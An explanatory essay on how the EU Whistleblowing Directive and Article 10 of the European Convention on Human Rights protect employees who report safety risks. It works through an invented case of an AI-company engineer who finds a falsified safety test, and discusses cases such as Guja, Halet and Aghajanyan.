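# Whistleblower protection for warning the public about safety risks in Europe, and how it applies to AI

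## Who counts as a whistleblower, and where a warning can go

A whistleblower is someone who learns through work of wrongdoing or danger and tells people who may be able to stop it. Employment law usually requires employees to be loyal and discreet, and many contracts add a promise of confidentiality, so a person who warns outsiders risks dismissal and sometimes a lawsuit. The main European statute protecting whistleblowers is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) (the Directive), which requires every EU country to protect people who report breaches of EU law that they came across at work. An older treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, guarantees freedom of expression, which also protects some people who speak out about their employer.

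Take an invented case. An engineer works at an AI company of 300 people somewhere in the EU. Two weeks after the company releases a new model, she looks for the results of a safety test that the law requires before release, a test of whether the model can help a user make a biological weapon. There are no results. The release checklist marks the test as passed, but the computing logs show that nobody ran it. Her manager signed the checklist, and customers are already using the model. (Whether EU law really requires such a test depends on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The case simply assumes that it does.)

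She can tell the company (internal reporting, in the Directive's terms), a public authority (external reporting) or the public (public disclosure).

### Employer, authority, public

According to the Directive's recitals (the numbered paragraphs of reasons that precede its articles), most whistleblowers report inside their organisation first, and doing so quickly gets the warning to people who are close to the problem and have the power to fix it. Someone at the company could take the model offline the same day and run the test. Articles 8 and 9 require private companies with 50 or more workers to keep a confidential reporting channel. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days, give it to an impartial person or department, and tell the engineer within three months of the acknowledgement what it has done or plans to do. A start-up of 30 people generally has no such duty unless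 national law or sector rules impose one, and its staff can go to an authority instead.

The engineer's manager signed the checklist, so if he learns of the report, he has a reason to get rid of her, and the company controls the logs that prove her point. *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* (Nowers, 2026) summarises interviews by the VoiceGuard research project with 16 whistleblowers and 32 lawyers, judges, psychologists and other professionals in six EU countries. The interviewees described internal channels that left reports unanswered, and organisations whose first impulse was to discredit the person rather than look into the report. Sixteen whistleblowers are too few to show how common this is, and someone whose report went smoothly is probably less likely to end up in such a study. But the whistleblowers also spoke of isolation at work and blacklisting, so the engineer has more to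 fear than dismissal.

A whistleblower doesn't have to try the company first. Article 10 of the Directive lets her go straight to a competent authority, which may be a regulator, the police, an anticorruption agency or an ombudsman, depending on the country and the subject. The authority has seven days to acknowledge the report, and then three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. If it has no power over the matter, it must pass the report to an authority that does. A whistleblower who reports to an EU body gets the same protection as one who reports to a national authority.

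For AI, the obvious EU body to warn is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Commission opened a reporting tool there at the end of November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). It lets people with a professional link to providers of general-purpose AI models (models able to do a wide range of tasks) or of certain AI systems report anonymously. Firms that build products on top of someone else's model have a separate complaints form, which requires a name and contact details. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reported at the launch that legal protection for the tool's users would start only in August 2026, so anyone who used it in the first eight months had to rely on its encryption to stay hidden.

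The authority must keep the engineer's identity confidential, but if only four people had access to those logs, managers will have a short list of suspects as soon as an inspector asks about the test. The authority may also be slow, or may close the case as minor, while she goes on working for the people she reported.

Public disclosure includes leaks to newspapers and, according to the recitals, social media posts and information given to elected officials, campaign groups, trade unions or professional bodies. Asking a union for advice is different from disclosing the story to it, because Article 3 leaves national rules on a worker's right to consult her union unchanged. Going public appeals to the engineer because customers could stop using the model the next day, but it also carries the greatest risk. If she puts her name to the story, she gives up confidentiality. The company can sue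 her for defamation, or over trade secrets, copyright or personal data, and according to the recitals she may have to pay legal fees up front, when she may be out of work. The Directive protects public disclosure only under set conditions, such as an earlier report that was not acted on or an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

Sometimes both the employer and the state punish a whistleblower. Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg and passed confidential client documents to the press in the LuxLeaks affair. According to the judgment in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), published by the legal database BAILII, PwC dismissed him, and the criminal courts then convicted and fined him. His dismissal and conviction came before the Directive existed, and LuxLeaks was one of the scandals that led the EU to adopt it.

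### What the Directive means by its terms

The Directive protects the reporting of *breaches*, which Article 5 defines as acts or omissions that are unlawful under the EU rules the Directive covers, or that defeat the object or purpose of those rules. These rules fall in listed areas, including product safety, transport safety, nuclear safety, the environment, public health, consumer protection and data protection. Leaving out a mandatory test is unlawful. A company that ran the test only on a small early version of the model that everyone knew would pass might keep to the letter of the rule while making the test worthless, and the words about object and purpose are meant to cover such cases.

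Whether something is a breach under this definition does not depend on how dangerous it is. A missing warning label on a toy can be a breach, while a product that could kill thousands of people is not one if it neither breaks a covered rule nor defeats the purpose of one. This gap matters most for *catastrophic risks*, which are risks of mass death or comparable damage, and *existential risks*, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a catastrophe, but humanity would probably recover, so the risk of it need not be existential. An engineer who fears that an AI model poses either kind of risk may have no breach to report if the model passed every required test.

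The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, had already recommended a broader definition to its members. Its *Recommendation CM/Rec(2014)7* (2014) counts as a whistleblower anyone who, through a working relationship, learns of "a threat or harm to the public interest" and reports it or makes it public. Under the Recommendation, national rules should cover at least violations of law and human rights, and risks to public health and safety and to the environment. The engineer with the fully tested model would fit this definition even if nobody had broken a law. But the Recommendation is not binding, and the EU, whose stated purpose was to enforce its own law better, limited its Directive to reports of breaches.

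The Directive is less strict about proof. A person may report *information on breaches*, which includes reasonable suspicions, breaches that are very likely to happen, and attempts to conceal breaches. The engineer only needs good reason to think, based on the logs, that nobody ran the test, and she keeps her protection if it later turns out that a contractor ran it on another system. The false entry on the checklist may count separately, as concealment. The Directive doesn't cover rumours or information that is already fully public.

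A *reporting person*, the Directive's term for a whistleblower, is a natural person who reports or publicly discloses information on breaches that he or she acquired through work-related activities. The term covers even someone who skips every authority and goes directly to a newspaper. *Public disclosure* means making information on breaches "available in the public domain".

*Retaliation* means any direct or indirect act or omission that occurs in a work-related context, is prompted by a report or public disclosure, and causes or may cause the reporting person unjustified detriment. An employer can retaliate by omission, for instance by not renewing a temporary contract. Because the report or disclosure must prompt the act, closing the engineer's whole department is not retaliation if the company had decided to do so before she said anything. A defamation suit does not clearly fit the words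 "work-related context", and the Directive deals with lawsuits separately, by giving the reporting person a defence.

### Who the Directive covers

Article 4 covers employees, civil servants, the self-employed, shareholders, board members (including non-executive ones), volunteers, paid and unpaid trainees, and people who work under contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. At the engineer's company, that would include a freelance tester on a three-week contract and an intern. Non-EU citizens have the same protection as EU citizens.

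Former employees can also report what they learned before they left, and job applicants can report what they learn during recruitment, for example if an interviewer mentions that the team skips a mandatory test. Applicants have no job to lose, but the company can still warn others in the industry not to hire them.

The Directive also protects people around the whistleblower. These include *facilitators*, who help with a report in a work-related context and whose help should stay confidential. A colleague who helps the engineer copy the logs is an example. The Directive also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer at work because of her report, such as a husband who works for the same company or one of its suppliers. It also protects a business that she owns or works for, since a large customer can hurt her by boycotting it.

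The Directive does not protect people who have no work-related link to the organisation they report on. A member of the public who gets an AI model to produce instructions for a weapon, and says so online, is not a "reporting person", however important the discovery. According to Recital 36, whistleblowers need special protection because they depend economically on the people they expose. Where that imbalance of power is missing, as with "ordinary complainants or citizen bystanders", the drafters saw no need for protection against retaliation.

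This explanation is convincing for dismissal and blacklisting, because a company can't fire someone who doesn't work for it. It is less convincing for lawsuits, because a company can sue an independent researcher as easily as an employee, and the Directive's recitals call litigation a serious deterrent to whistleblowing. An outsider who is sued has to rely on the general law of free speech.

### A treaty and a directive

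That general law includes Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right "to receive and impart information and ideas without interference by public authority". All 46 members of the Council of Europe, including every EU country, have signed the Convention. The Council of Europe's *The European Convention on Human Rights* explains that a person can complain about a country to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, but only after using up every possible appeal at home. The Convention binds states, which is why Halet's case names Luxembourg and not PwC. If the Court finds a violation, the country has to put things right for the person and may also have to change its practice.

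Article 10 can still protect people who work for private companies. The Court said in *Halet* that it applies to the workplace in general, and that a state must in certain cases protect free expression even against interference by private persons. So if the engineer's employer fired her and the national courts upheld the dismissal, she could complain to the Court that her country had failed to protect her speech. The Court would weigh that speech against the loyalty and discretion she owed her employer. It decides case by case and has declined to give an abstract definition of a whistleblower, so it can consider people whom the Directive's lists leave out. But nobody can look up beforehand whether they would be protected, and a ruling may come years after the dismissal.

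EU law is the other layer, and its effect depends on the type of act. Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (2012), a *regulation*, such as the AI Act, is binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all member states. A *directive* binds each country only as to the result, and leaves the form and methods to national authorities. Each country therefore has to write the rules into its own law, which EU lawyers call transposition. The general deadline for transposing the Directive was 17 December 2021. In practice, an engineer in Milan relies on the Italian statute that transposes it.

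The two statutes can differ because the Directive sets only minimum standards. Article 25 allows countries to give whistleblowers more protection than the Directive requires, but forbids them to use the Directive as a reason to reduce existing protection. Countries may extend protection to subjects outside the EU's list and decide whether companies and authorities have to accept anonymous reports. After a risk assessment, they may also require firms with fewer than 50 workers to set up internal reporting channels. The EU chose minimum standards partly because some countries already had stronger laws. *European Union directives*, a guide on the EU's legal website, EUR-Lex, gives this as the usual reason for setting minimum standards.

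The Directive sets a minimum that some countries have not met. By April 2026 all 27 had passed a law, but the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) considered none of them fully compliant. Such a shortfall can be serious for an employee of a private company. If a country puts a directive into national law badly or not at all, a person can in some circumstances rely on its text in court against the state, but not against another private party, as EUR-Lex explains. If national law left out a clear right in the Directive, a civil servant could therefore invoke it against the government that employs her, but the engineer could not invoke it against her company and might have to sue the state for compensation instead.

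## The human rights test for going public

A whistleblower whom no statute covers can still rely on Article 10 of the Convention in the national courts, as Raphaël Halet had to do in Luxembourg. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), Luxembourg had two provisions on whistleblowers when he stood trial, but its Court of Appeal found that neither applied to him. The Court of Appeal instead judged him under Article 10, using six criteria that the European Court had set out in 2008 in the case of Iacob Guja, a Moldovan press officer.

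### How Article 10 came to cover leaks

Article 10 lets states restrict freedom of expression for specific purposes, such as protecting public safety, protecting reputations and keeping confidential information secret. A restriction must have a basis in law, pursue one of these purposes and be "necessary in a democratic society". Whistleblower cases are usually about necessity, which depends on whether there was a pressing reason to punish the speaker and whether the punishment was proportionate.

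The Court had applied Article 10 to disputes at work before 2008. In 2000, for instance, it ruled for a Spanish television presenter whose employer had dismissed him after he criticised the management in a newspaper. But he had only voiced an opinion, and the Court still had no test for employees who disclosed confidential information.

Guja ran the press department of Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office. He divulged two documents that showed a high-ranking politician interfering in pending criminal proceedings, according to *Whistleblowers and freedom to impart and to receive information* (2024), a factsheet on the European Court of Human Rights' case law. Weber's *Court rules on retaliation against Moldavian whistleblower* reports that newspapers published his disclosures and the office dismissed him in 2003. The Court's Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges, ruled for him unanimously and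 awarded him 10,000 euros, according to its press release, *Grand Chamber judgment Guja v. Moldova* (2008). The judges reasoned that when an employee is the only person, or one of very few, who knows what is happening at work, that employee is best placed to warn the employer or the public.

The test from this case applies only to people who owe someone loyalty and discretion. In 2017 the Court ruled in the case of four organisations in Bosnia and Herzegovina that had written to the authorities to complain about a candidate for director of a radio station. They owed the station no loyalty, so the Court did not ask whether they could have raised the matter more discreetly. It judged the letter under the ordinary law of defamation and free speech, and the organisations lost. An employee has to meet more conditions than an outsider, but if she meets them, the Court may excuse her for breaking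 a confidence.

### The six criteria at work

The Court generally expects a worker to tell a superior or another competent authority first, and to go to the public only as a last resort, where anything else is clearly impracticable. This is because an internal report serves the public interest without much disloyalty to the employer. The Court makes exceptions where the internal channel is unreliable or ineffective, where the worker is likely to suffer retaliation, or where the information concerns the very essence of the employer's business.

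A Romanian case from 2013, *Bucur and Toma*, easily met these exceptions. At a press conference, an employee of the Romanian Intelligence Service released recordings showing that the service had tapped the telephones of journalists and politicians. The service had no official procedure for reporting irregularities, and these ones involved his own superiors, so an internal complaint would probably have achieved nothing. The Court found that his criminal conviction violated Article 10.

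*Bathellier v. France* (2010) is a discouraging precedent for anyone with a safety warning. The energy company EDF-GDF dismissed an employee who had written to the prefect, the local representative of the French state, that the electricity networks were dilapidated and a risk to public safety. The Court rejected his complaint as manifestly ill-founded, although he had written only to an official and not to the press. He had known about the internal channels and gave no convincing reason for not using them, and the Court also thought that he had exaggerated and mixed in personal remarks.

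The Court has since become less strict about the order. The Council of Europe's 2014 Recommendation, which the Court often cites, sets no order among the channels and makes the choice depend on the circumstances of each case. In *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021), the Court referred to this principle and did not decide whether the applicant had to use the internal channels first.

The second criterion is the *public interest* in the information. Guja's documents concerned the separation of powers and a politician's misconduct, both classic subjects of political speech. *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011) showed that bad working conditions can be enough. A geriatric nurse at a state-owned care company thought it had too few staff to look after its patients properly. She filed a criminal complaint against the company, which dismissed her without notice, and the German courts refused to reinstate her.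 She won in Strasbourg, where the Court considered information about such shortcomings important enough to outweigh the company's reputation and business interests. The patients often could not defend their own rights, and the nursing staff would be the first to notice that something was wrong.

The Court decided *Gawlik* on the *authenticity* criterion. A doctor at a hospital in Liechtenstein suspected a colleague of practising active euthanasia on patients. He bypassed the hospital's complaints system and filed a criminal complaint, and the case attracted a lot of media attention. The suspicion turned out to be unfounded, and the hospital dismissed him without notice. The Court accepted that he had no improper motive. It also repeated that whistleblowers can be wrong and keep their protection, since nobody who files a complaint in good faith can foresee how the investigation will end. But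 it found that he had been negligent in not verifying the information as far as the circumstances allowed. It ruled against him, partly because the accusation had harmed the reputations of the hospital and the colleague.

When Heinisch and Gawlik took their concerns outside the workplace, both first went to prosecutors, not the public. The Court counted it in Heinisch's favour that she had not immediately gone to the media or handed out flyers. Their cases explain the criteria well, but someone who goes to a newspaper first can expect stricter treatment on at least two of them, the channel and good faith.

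The Court weighs *harm to the employer* against the public interest in the disclosure. In *Guja* it accepted that the leak could undermine confidence in the prosecutors' independence, but found that the public interest outweighed that harm. In *Bucur and Toma* it found that revealing illegal surveillance mattered more than the damage to public confidence in the intelligence service.

*Good faith* is mostly about motive. A personal grudge or the hope of gain weakens the claim, and so does a lack of evidence. A Portuguese corporal who accused a commander of misusing public money, based on what he admitted was a rumour, lost his case in 2016. A British prison officer who sold information to a journalist lost in 2021. According to the NGO Whistleblower Netzwerk, which intervened in Halet's case, the Directive has no good-faith condition. Someone who is right about a danger but has a grudge against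 her manager may therefore do better under the Directive than under Article 10.

The last criterion is the *severity of the sanction*. The Court regards dismissal without notice as the heaviest penalty in employment law, because it damages a career and frightens colleagues who might otherwise speak up. A severe penalty can decide a case by itself. In *Marchenko v. Ukraine* (2009), a teacher at a public picket accused his school's director of misappropriating public funds, but he didn't have enough proof. The Court thought that the Ukrainian courts were entitled to convict him of defamation, but he won because it considered his one-year prison sentence excessive, even though it was suspended.

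The Court checks the criteria one by one, in no fixed order and without ranking them, and then makes an overall judgment.

### Halet's sixteen documents

Halet's employer, PwC, asked the Luxembourg tax authorities for advance rulings on how they would tax its multinational clients, and the terms were very favourable. An auditor whom the judgment calls A.D. copied 45,000 pages of confidential documents in October 2010, the day before he left the firm. He gave them to a journalist the following summer, and they led to a television programme in May 2012. Halet saw it and wrote to the journalist ten days later, offering more documents. Between October and December 2012 he handed over fourteen tax returns and two covering letters by attaching them to unsent drafts in an email account that both men could open. Some of these documents appeared in a second programme in June 2013, and a consortium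 of investigative journalists put all sixteen online in November 2014.

PwC traced the leak to Halet. He signed a settlement under which PwC limited its claim to one symbolic euro but could register a mortgage of 10 million euros on his assets. The firm then dismissed him. A court later convicted him of theft, breach of professional secrecy and other offences, and gave him a nine-month suspended prison sentence and a 1,000-euro fine. In 2017 the Court of Appeal dropped the prison sentence, leaving only the fine and the symbolic euro.

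The Court of Appeal carefully applied the six criteria. It accepted that the documents were genuine, that Halet had acted in good faith and that the media had been his only realistic option. But A.D. had already started the public debate, and the judges thought the tax returns added nothing "essential, new and previously unknown" to it, so they gave more weight to the harm to PwC. A.D. was eventually acquitted for handing over his own, far larger set of documents. Halet took his case to Strasbourg, where a Chamber ruled in May 2021, by five votes to two, that there had been no violation (European Court of Human Rights, 2023, press release).

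In February 2023 the Grand Chamber disagreed and ruled for Halet by twelve votes to five. It thought the Court of Appeal had taken too narrow a view of the public interest. A public debate can go on for years and draw on new material, and people sometimes have to raise an alarm several times before anyone acts. The tax returns also made a technical subject easier to follow, because any taxpayer can understand a tax return and these belonged to well-known companies.

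The Grand Chamber also found that the Court of Appeal had considered only the harm to PwC and had not assessed how large it was. The firm had a difficult year and then grew. Courts must now weigh all the detrimental effects of a disclosure, including harm to third parties and to the public. In Halet's case, these included the damage to PwC's clients, the public interest in punishing theft, and the trust that professional secrecy protects. The Grand Chamber weighed these effects itself and found that the public interest in the tax returns outweighed them all. Halet received 15,000 euros in damages and 40,000 euros for his costs.

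The Grand Chamber used the case to restate the whole test. It confirmed the rule from *Gawlik* on honest mistakes. The public interest can be European or international, so a leak that matters little in a small country may still count because of what it reveals to neighbouring countries. When courts assess the penalty, they must consider the dismissal, the prosecution and the fine together. Voorhoof (2023) welcomed the judgment in *Case law Strasbourg Halet v Luxembourg Luxleaks Grand Chamber strengthens whistleblowers protection*. That seems mostly right, but the new rule on harm could hurt future whistleblowers, because employers can now point to damage to their customers, their suppliers and the public as well as to themselves.

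### Conduct that breaks no law

The tax practices that Halet exposed were legal in Luxembourg, so the Grand Chamber had to decide when an employee may disclose secrets about lawful conduct. It named three kinds of information that can justify whistleblowing.

- Unlawful acts or practices, in which the public interest is particularly strong.
- Acts or practices that are lawful but reprehensible. The understaffing in *Heinisch* is the Court's own example of how important such information can be.
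- Information about how public authorities function that sparks a debate and is controversial enough for the public to have a legitimate interest in knowing it, so that people can judge for themselves "whether or not it reveals harm to the public interest".

The public interest normally decreases from the first kind to the third. The Court added that information about private companies, such as their commercial practices or the accountability of their directors, may in certain cases be of public interest.

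The law usually takes years to catch up with a new danger. Until it does, a person who learns at work that a product or process could kill many people may have no unlawful act to point to, and the Directive requires a breach. Under Article 10, she can argue that it was reprehensible for the managers to carry on when they knew about the danger. If experts disagree about how serious the danger is, she may not be able to show this. She can then argue that the public has a right to the evidence in order to decide whether anything is wrong. This argument could matter a great deal for disputed risks such as catastrophes caused by AI, but it is weaker than pointing to unlawful or reprehensible conduct. The Court described this third kind of information with public authorities in mind, and said only that it "cannot be ruled out" that private companies are covered too. Her position is probably better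 if her documents show that a regulator knew about the danger and did nothing, because they then concern a public authority directly.

Whether the conduct is lawful also affects the choice of channel. The Court saw no point in making Halet ask his superiors at PwC to stop tax optimisation, which was legal and part of the firm's ordinary business. Where the information concerns an employer's normal and lawful activities, a whistleblower may go directly to an outside channel, including the media "where necessary". Someone who reveals a lawful practice can therefore have more freedom to go to the press than someone who reveals a crime, although the public interest in the information normally carries less weight.

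It isn't clear how far this reasoning extends. PwC could not have stopped tax optimisation without losing much of its business, but a factory that stores a dangerous chemical can quickly move it somewhere safer, whether or not the law requires it. An employee who worries about the chemical should probably still tell her manager first, because her manager could fix the problem.

Five of the 17 judges dissented. Judge Kjølbro dissented in a separate statement, and Judges Ravarani, Mourou-Vikström, Chanturia and Sabato wrote a joint opinion. The four agreed with most of the restated criteria but objected to the third kind of information, the kind that sparks debate. They wanted strict criteria because whistleblower status can free a person from criminal liability. They thought it fairly easy to tell whether something is illegal and much harder to tell whether it is reprehensible, while almost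 anything can spark a debate, including a leader's health or a politician's bank balance. They feared that professional secrecy would lose its substance. They also thought the majority had misused *Fressoz and Roire v. France* (1999), which protected journalists who had published a company director's tax assessments but not whoever had leaked them. The four judges pointed out that a doctor or bank employee behind such a leak would still face prosecution.

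The examples of the leader's health and the politician's bank balance are a little unfair to the majority. The majority said that curiosity about a subject is not enough, and that courts must consider the interests the duty of secrecy was meant to protect. For medical records, those interests are substantial. The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. The majority never said which of the three kinds of information Halet's tax returns belonged to. It agreed that the practices could be seen as alarming or scandalous, which sounds like the second kind, but it also relied on what the returns added to a public debate, which sounds like the third. If the leading judgment leaves this open, an employee without a lawyer has little chance of working out how the test applies to her own documents.

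### Warnings about safety since 2024

*Aghajanyan v. Armenia* (2024), a European Court of Human Rights case, concerned a warning about chemical waste. Ishkhan Aghajanyan was a senior researcher at Nairit, a large chemical factory that was mostly privately owned. The factory stored a lacquer, a by-product of rubber production, that it could no longer sell. From 2006 he sent his managers several reports about the lacquer and proposed turning it into anti-corrosion paint, with little result. In April 2010 he told a newspaper that 1,000 tons of lacquer could ignite at any moment. In the same interview he complained about salaries, called the factory a zoo and accused the management of indifference. The factory dismissed him the next month.

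The Armenian courts upheld the dismissal, reasoning that Aghajanyan had revealed commercial secrets, which under the factory's internal rules included the storage of raw materials. But the dismissal order said that his claims were false, and nobody explained how a false claim could be a secret. In October 2024 the Court found unanimously that Armenia had failed to protect his freedom of expression. The Armenian judges had not examined whether his statements were true, why he had given the interview, what his reports to his superiors had achieved, or what harm the factory had suffered. They had also ignored the public interest in the environment, health and safety at work. According to news articles that Aghajanyan submitted, an explosion and a fire occurred in August 2017 in a part of the factory where lacquer was stored.

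The European Court of Human Rights never decided whether Aghajanyan was a whistleblower. *Article 10 Whistle-blowing*, a summary of the case law by the Court's Registry, lists his case among those that merely raise related issues. *Protection of employees reporting on environmental risks arising from industrial activities* (Miñarro Yanini, 2025) calls the use of the general right to free expression "a solution, but not the appropriate one". The label may not have mattered much in practice, since the questions that the Armenian courts failed to ask are nearly the same as the Guja criteria. The Court found that nobody had weighed the warning against the duty of loyalty, but it did not weigh them itself, so the judgment leaves those questions open.

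A week later the Court ruled for Nikolay Gostev, a Moscow Metro employee. He was the president of a new trade union, which held protests about safety after a series of technical accidents in 2016, according to the statement of facts in the European Court of Human Rights' *Gostev v. Russia* (2019). JURIST's *ECHR rules Russia violated freedom of expression* (2024) reports that he also gave two interviews about the frequent incidents, and that the Metro dismissed him. His allegations concerned the safety of the Metro and interested a large group of people, according to the Court's notice on the case, *Judgment concerning the Russian Federation* (2024). The Court treated the case mainly as one about irregularities in the public sector, though it took its whistleblower case law into account. The ruling could do little for Gostev, because Russia had ceased to be a party to the Convention in September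 2022.

Both men had told the press about a physical danger to other people, and both won. These judgments are more encouraging than *Bathellier*, but they are weak evidence of how the Court would treat a well-reasoned dismissal, because there are only two of them and the national courts or authorities had handled both cases badly. The most recent examples in the Registry's summary, last updated on 28 February 2026, are from 2024. One is *Hrachya Harutyunyan v. Armenia*, in which a man had confidentially reported a former colleague to the company for alleged corruption. The colleague sued, and the authorities seized the man's flat and car to pay the damages. The man also won in Strasbourg, again largely because the national courts had ignored his public-interest arguments.

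### A test that comes after the event

An employee who is deciding whether to call a journalist can influence three of the six criteria. She can try her manager first, check her facts, and make sure that she isn't acting out of spite or for money. She has little control over the other three. Judges will decide years later how much the information mattered. The harm to her employer depends partly on the press, since the Luxembourg Court of Appeal reasoned that a leak damages the public's trust more when it gets more coverage. The sanction depends on what her employer and the prosecutors do, and harsher treatment strengthens her case in Strasbourg.

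The outcome may be hard to predict even when the facts are clear. By the time Halet's case reached the Grand Chamber, both sides agreed that he had used an acceptable channel, that his documents were genuine and of public interest, and that he had acted in good faith. They mainly disagreed about how to weigh the sixteen documents against the harm done by the leak. Over the two rounds in Strasbourg, judges cast 14 votes for him and 10 against, so his lawyer could not have predicted the outcome in 2012.

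Whistleblower Netzwerk wanted more protection for people like Halet, but it told the Court that the criteria had provided legal certainty for years. This is partly right, because the cases show that it is risky to rely on rumour, take money or skip a working internal channel without a good reason. But someone who avoids these risks still can't tell whether she will win.

If national judges have examined the facts carefully and applied the criteria, the Strasbourg court needs strong reasons to replace their view with its own. A thorough national judgment against a whistleblower is therefore harder to overturn than a careless one. Careless judgments, as in Armenia, are weak evidence of how a thorough one would have come out.

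The test's flexibility protected Halet, whom a fixed list of illegal acts would have left out. But the protection comes late and is often small. Aghajanyan waited more than fourteen years from his dismissal to his judgment. The Court awarded him 4,500 euros in damages and refused his claim for lost salary. After Guja won his case in 2008, the Moldovan courts ordered his reinstatement, but the Prosecutor General's Office dismissed him again ten days after he returned. He won a second judgment only in 2018.

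None of the six criteria specifically addresses urgency. Danger counts towards the public interest in a disclosure and may help to explain why an internal report would have been useless, but the Court does not list imminent danger as a separate exception to reporting internally first. The Directive, by contrast, sets fixed conditions for public disclosure, which a worker can at least check before she contacts a newspaper.

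## When EU law protects going public because reporting failed or would be useless

As Abazi, Kafteranis and Kierans point out in *Handbook on Whistleblowing Jurisprudence*, a court applying the Directive doesn't have to weigh the harm to the employer as the Strasbourg court does. Someone who goes public has to meet the conditions in Article 6, which apply to every whistleblower, and one of the conditions in Article 15, which apply only to public disclosure.

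### Reasonable grounds

Article 6, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, requires whistleblowers to have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when they reported it and that it fell within the Directive's scope. Recital 32 of *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* adds that the belief must be reasonable given the circumstances and the information they had at that time. The engineer therefore does not lose her protection because of an honest mistake about the test.

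She also keeps her protection if she reasonably thinks that the Directive covers the rule requiring the test, even if a court later disagrees. This helps because, according to NEIWA (2026), the network of national whistleblowing authorities, people often can't tell whether the Directive covers their concern.

A whistleblower's motives are irrelevant under recital 32, unlike under the European Court of Human Rights' case law. Górski, in *Interactions between the Interpretation of Article 10 ECHR and the EU Directive*, attributes the difference to the Directive's purpose, which he takes to be protecting the EU's financial interests rather than free speech as such. That is too narrow, since the Directive also covers nuclear safety and public health, but his argument works just as well if the purpose is enforcing EU law in general, because a true report of a missing safety test is useful to a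 regulator whatever the whistleblower's motive.

Some countries wrongly impose conditions on protection, including conditions about the whistleblower's motives, according to Whistleblowing Monitor's *Conformity Check*, which summarises the European Commission's 2024 report on the national laws. One country covers only reports made to protect the public interest, according to EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2024)269* (2024).

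People who knowingly report false information get no protection, and Article 23 of the Directive requires countries to penalise them and provide for compensating any damage they cause. Someone who sincerely believes what she reports, but without good reason, is also unprotected, though the Directive doesn't require countries to punish her.

Some of NEIWA's members propose a stricter rule, under which a report would also have to be sufficiently substantiated and whoever receives it would check this. The rule might appeal to authorities that receive many vague complaints, but companies receive reports too, so the engineer's employer would be the first to decide whether she deserves protection from it. The proposal also fits badly with recital 43, which covers people who have reasonable suspicions but no positive evidence.

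### One condition is enough

Article 15(1) protects public disclosure if the person meets any one of three conditions:

- An earlier report brought no appropriate action in time (the failed-report condition).
- The person has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may constitute an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest (the danger condition).
- The person has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success (the ineffective-authority condition).

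Article 15 does not apply to people who go to the press under certain national press-freedom rules.

None of these conditions requires the engineer to have told her employer. Countries must encourage people to report internally first, but only where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the person sees no risk of retaliation. Recital 62 describes cases where an authority is better placed to act, such as when someone might destroy evidence or when people's health and safety requires urgent action.

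Reporting *only* to the employer is probably not enough for the failed-report condition, which requires the person to have reported "internally and externally, or directly externally". Górski's paraphrase suggests that an unanswered internal report would be enough, and his reading has some support because the condition mentions the company's deadline as well as the authority's. But recital 79 also refers to "internal and external reporting", so an engineer who relied on his reading would be taking a large risk. In *Himov*, a national court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a whistleblower must report both internally and externally. According to Abazi and colleagues, the Court indicated that the questions were manifestly inadmissible because it had too little information, so the issue remains unresolved.

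Read literally, the failed-report condition also doesn't cover an ignored report to an EU body such as the AI Office, because the Directive defines a competent authority as a national one. Article 6 protects people who report to EU bodies under the same conditions as people who report to national authorities, and a court would probably extend this to Article 15. The engineer can avoid the problem by sending the same report to a national authority.

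### Counting the months

Suppose the engineer makes her first report on 2 November 2026. The table shows the deadlines both if she goes straight to an authority and if she first gives the company all the time it is allowed.

| Step | Authority only | Company, then authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report to the company | none | 2 November 2026 |
| Company must acknowledge it by | none | 9 November 2026 |
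| Company must give feedback by | none | 9 February 2027 |
| Report to the authority | 2 November 2026 | 10 February 2027 |
| Authority must acknowledge it by | 9 November 2026 | 17 February 2027 |
| Authority must give feedback by | 2 February 2027 | 10 May 2027 |
| The same, in a justified case | 2 May 2027 | 10 August 2027 |

If the company never acknowledges the report, its three months start when the seven days end. The Directive doesn't specify when the authority's three or six months start. The table counts them from the report, but if they start from the acknowledgement, the authority's deadlines can fall up to a week later.

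If nobody does anything useful, the engineer therefore has to wait between about three months and nine and a half months after her first report, until 17 August 2027 at the latest, before she can safely go public. She doesn't need the company's answer before she contacts an authority, so if she reports to both on the same day, she waits about six months at most.

A lawyer could argue that the engineer need not wait the full three months before going public. Article 11 requires feedback "within a reasonable timeframe not exceeding three months", so three months is the maximum, and two weeks might be reasonable for a dangerous product that customers are already using. But the engineer would be risking her job on a judge agreeing, and a case that urgent may fit the danger condition better.

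The wait can also be longer. The Directive doesn't specify whether the three months start again if the authority passes the report on because it has no power over the matter. Recital 67 allows the extension to six months where the nature and complexity of the case require it, but no provision expressly obliges the authority to tell the engineer that it is taking longer. If she has heard nothing by 2 February, she should probably ask the authority in writing before she calls a journalist.

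NEIWA's submission includes a proposal to extend the feedback deadline to a year for extremely complex cases, partly because organisations under investigation are slow to hand over documents. The same deadline determines when a whistleblower can go public because a report has failed, so unless the EU set separate deadlines, a company could delay public disclosure by stalling the investigation.

### An authority that answers but does little

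An authority can meet its deadline by sending a letter about action it only plans to take, because that counts as *feedback*. *Follow-up* is also broad and includes closing the case. Members of NEIWA complain that virtually any procedure after a report arrives counts as follow-up. The failed-report condition is stricter, because it depends on whether there was *appropriate action*. Under recital 79, this is an objective question about whether the authority did its job of checking the allegations and ending any breach. The answer depends on the circumstances and the kind of rule involved.

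Suppose the authority writes to the engineer on 29 January 2027, just within the deadline. It says that it asked the company about the test, the company replied that the model had passed, and the case is closed. This is probably not appropriate action, because the authority has only repeated the claim she disputes and nobody has looked at the logs.

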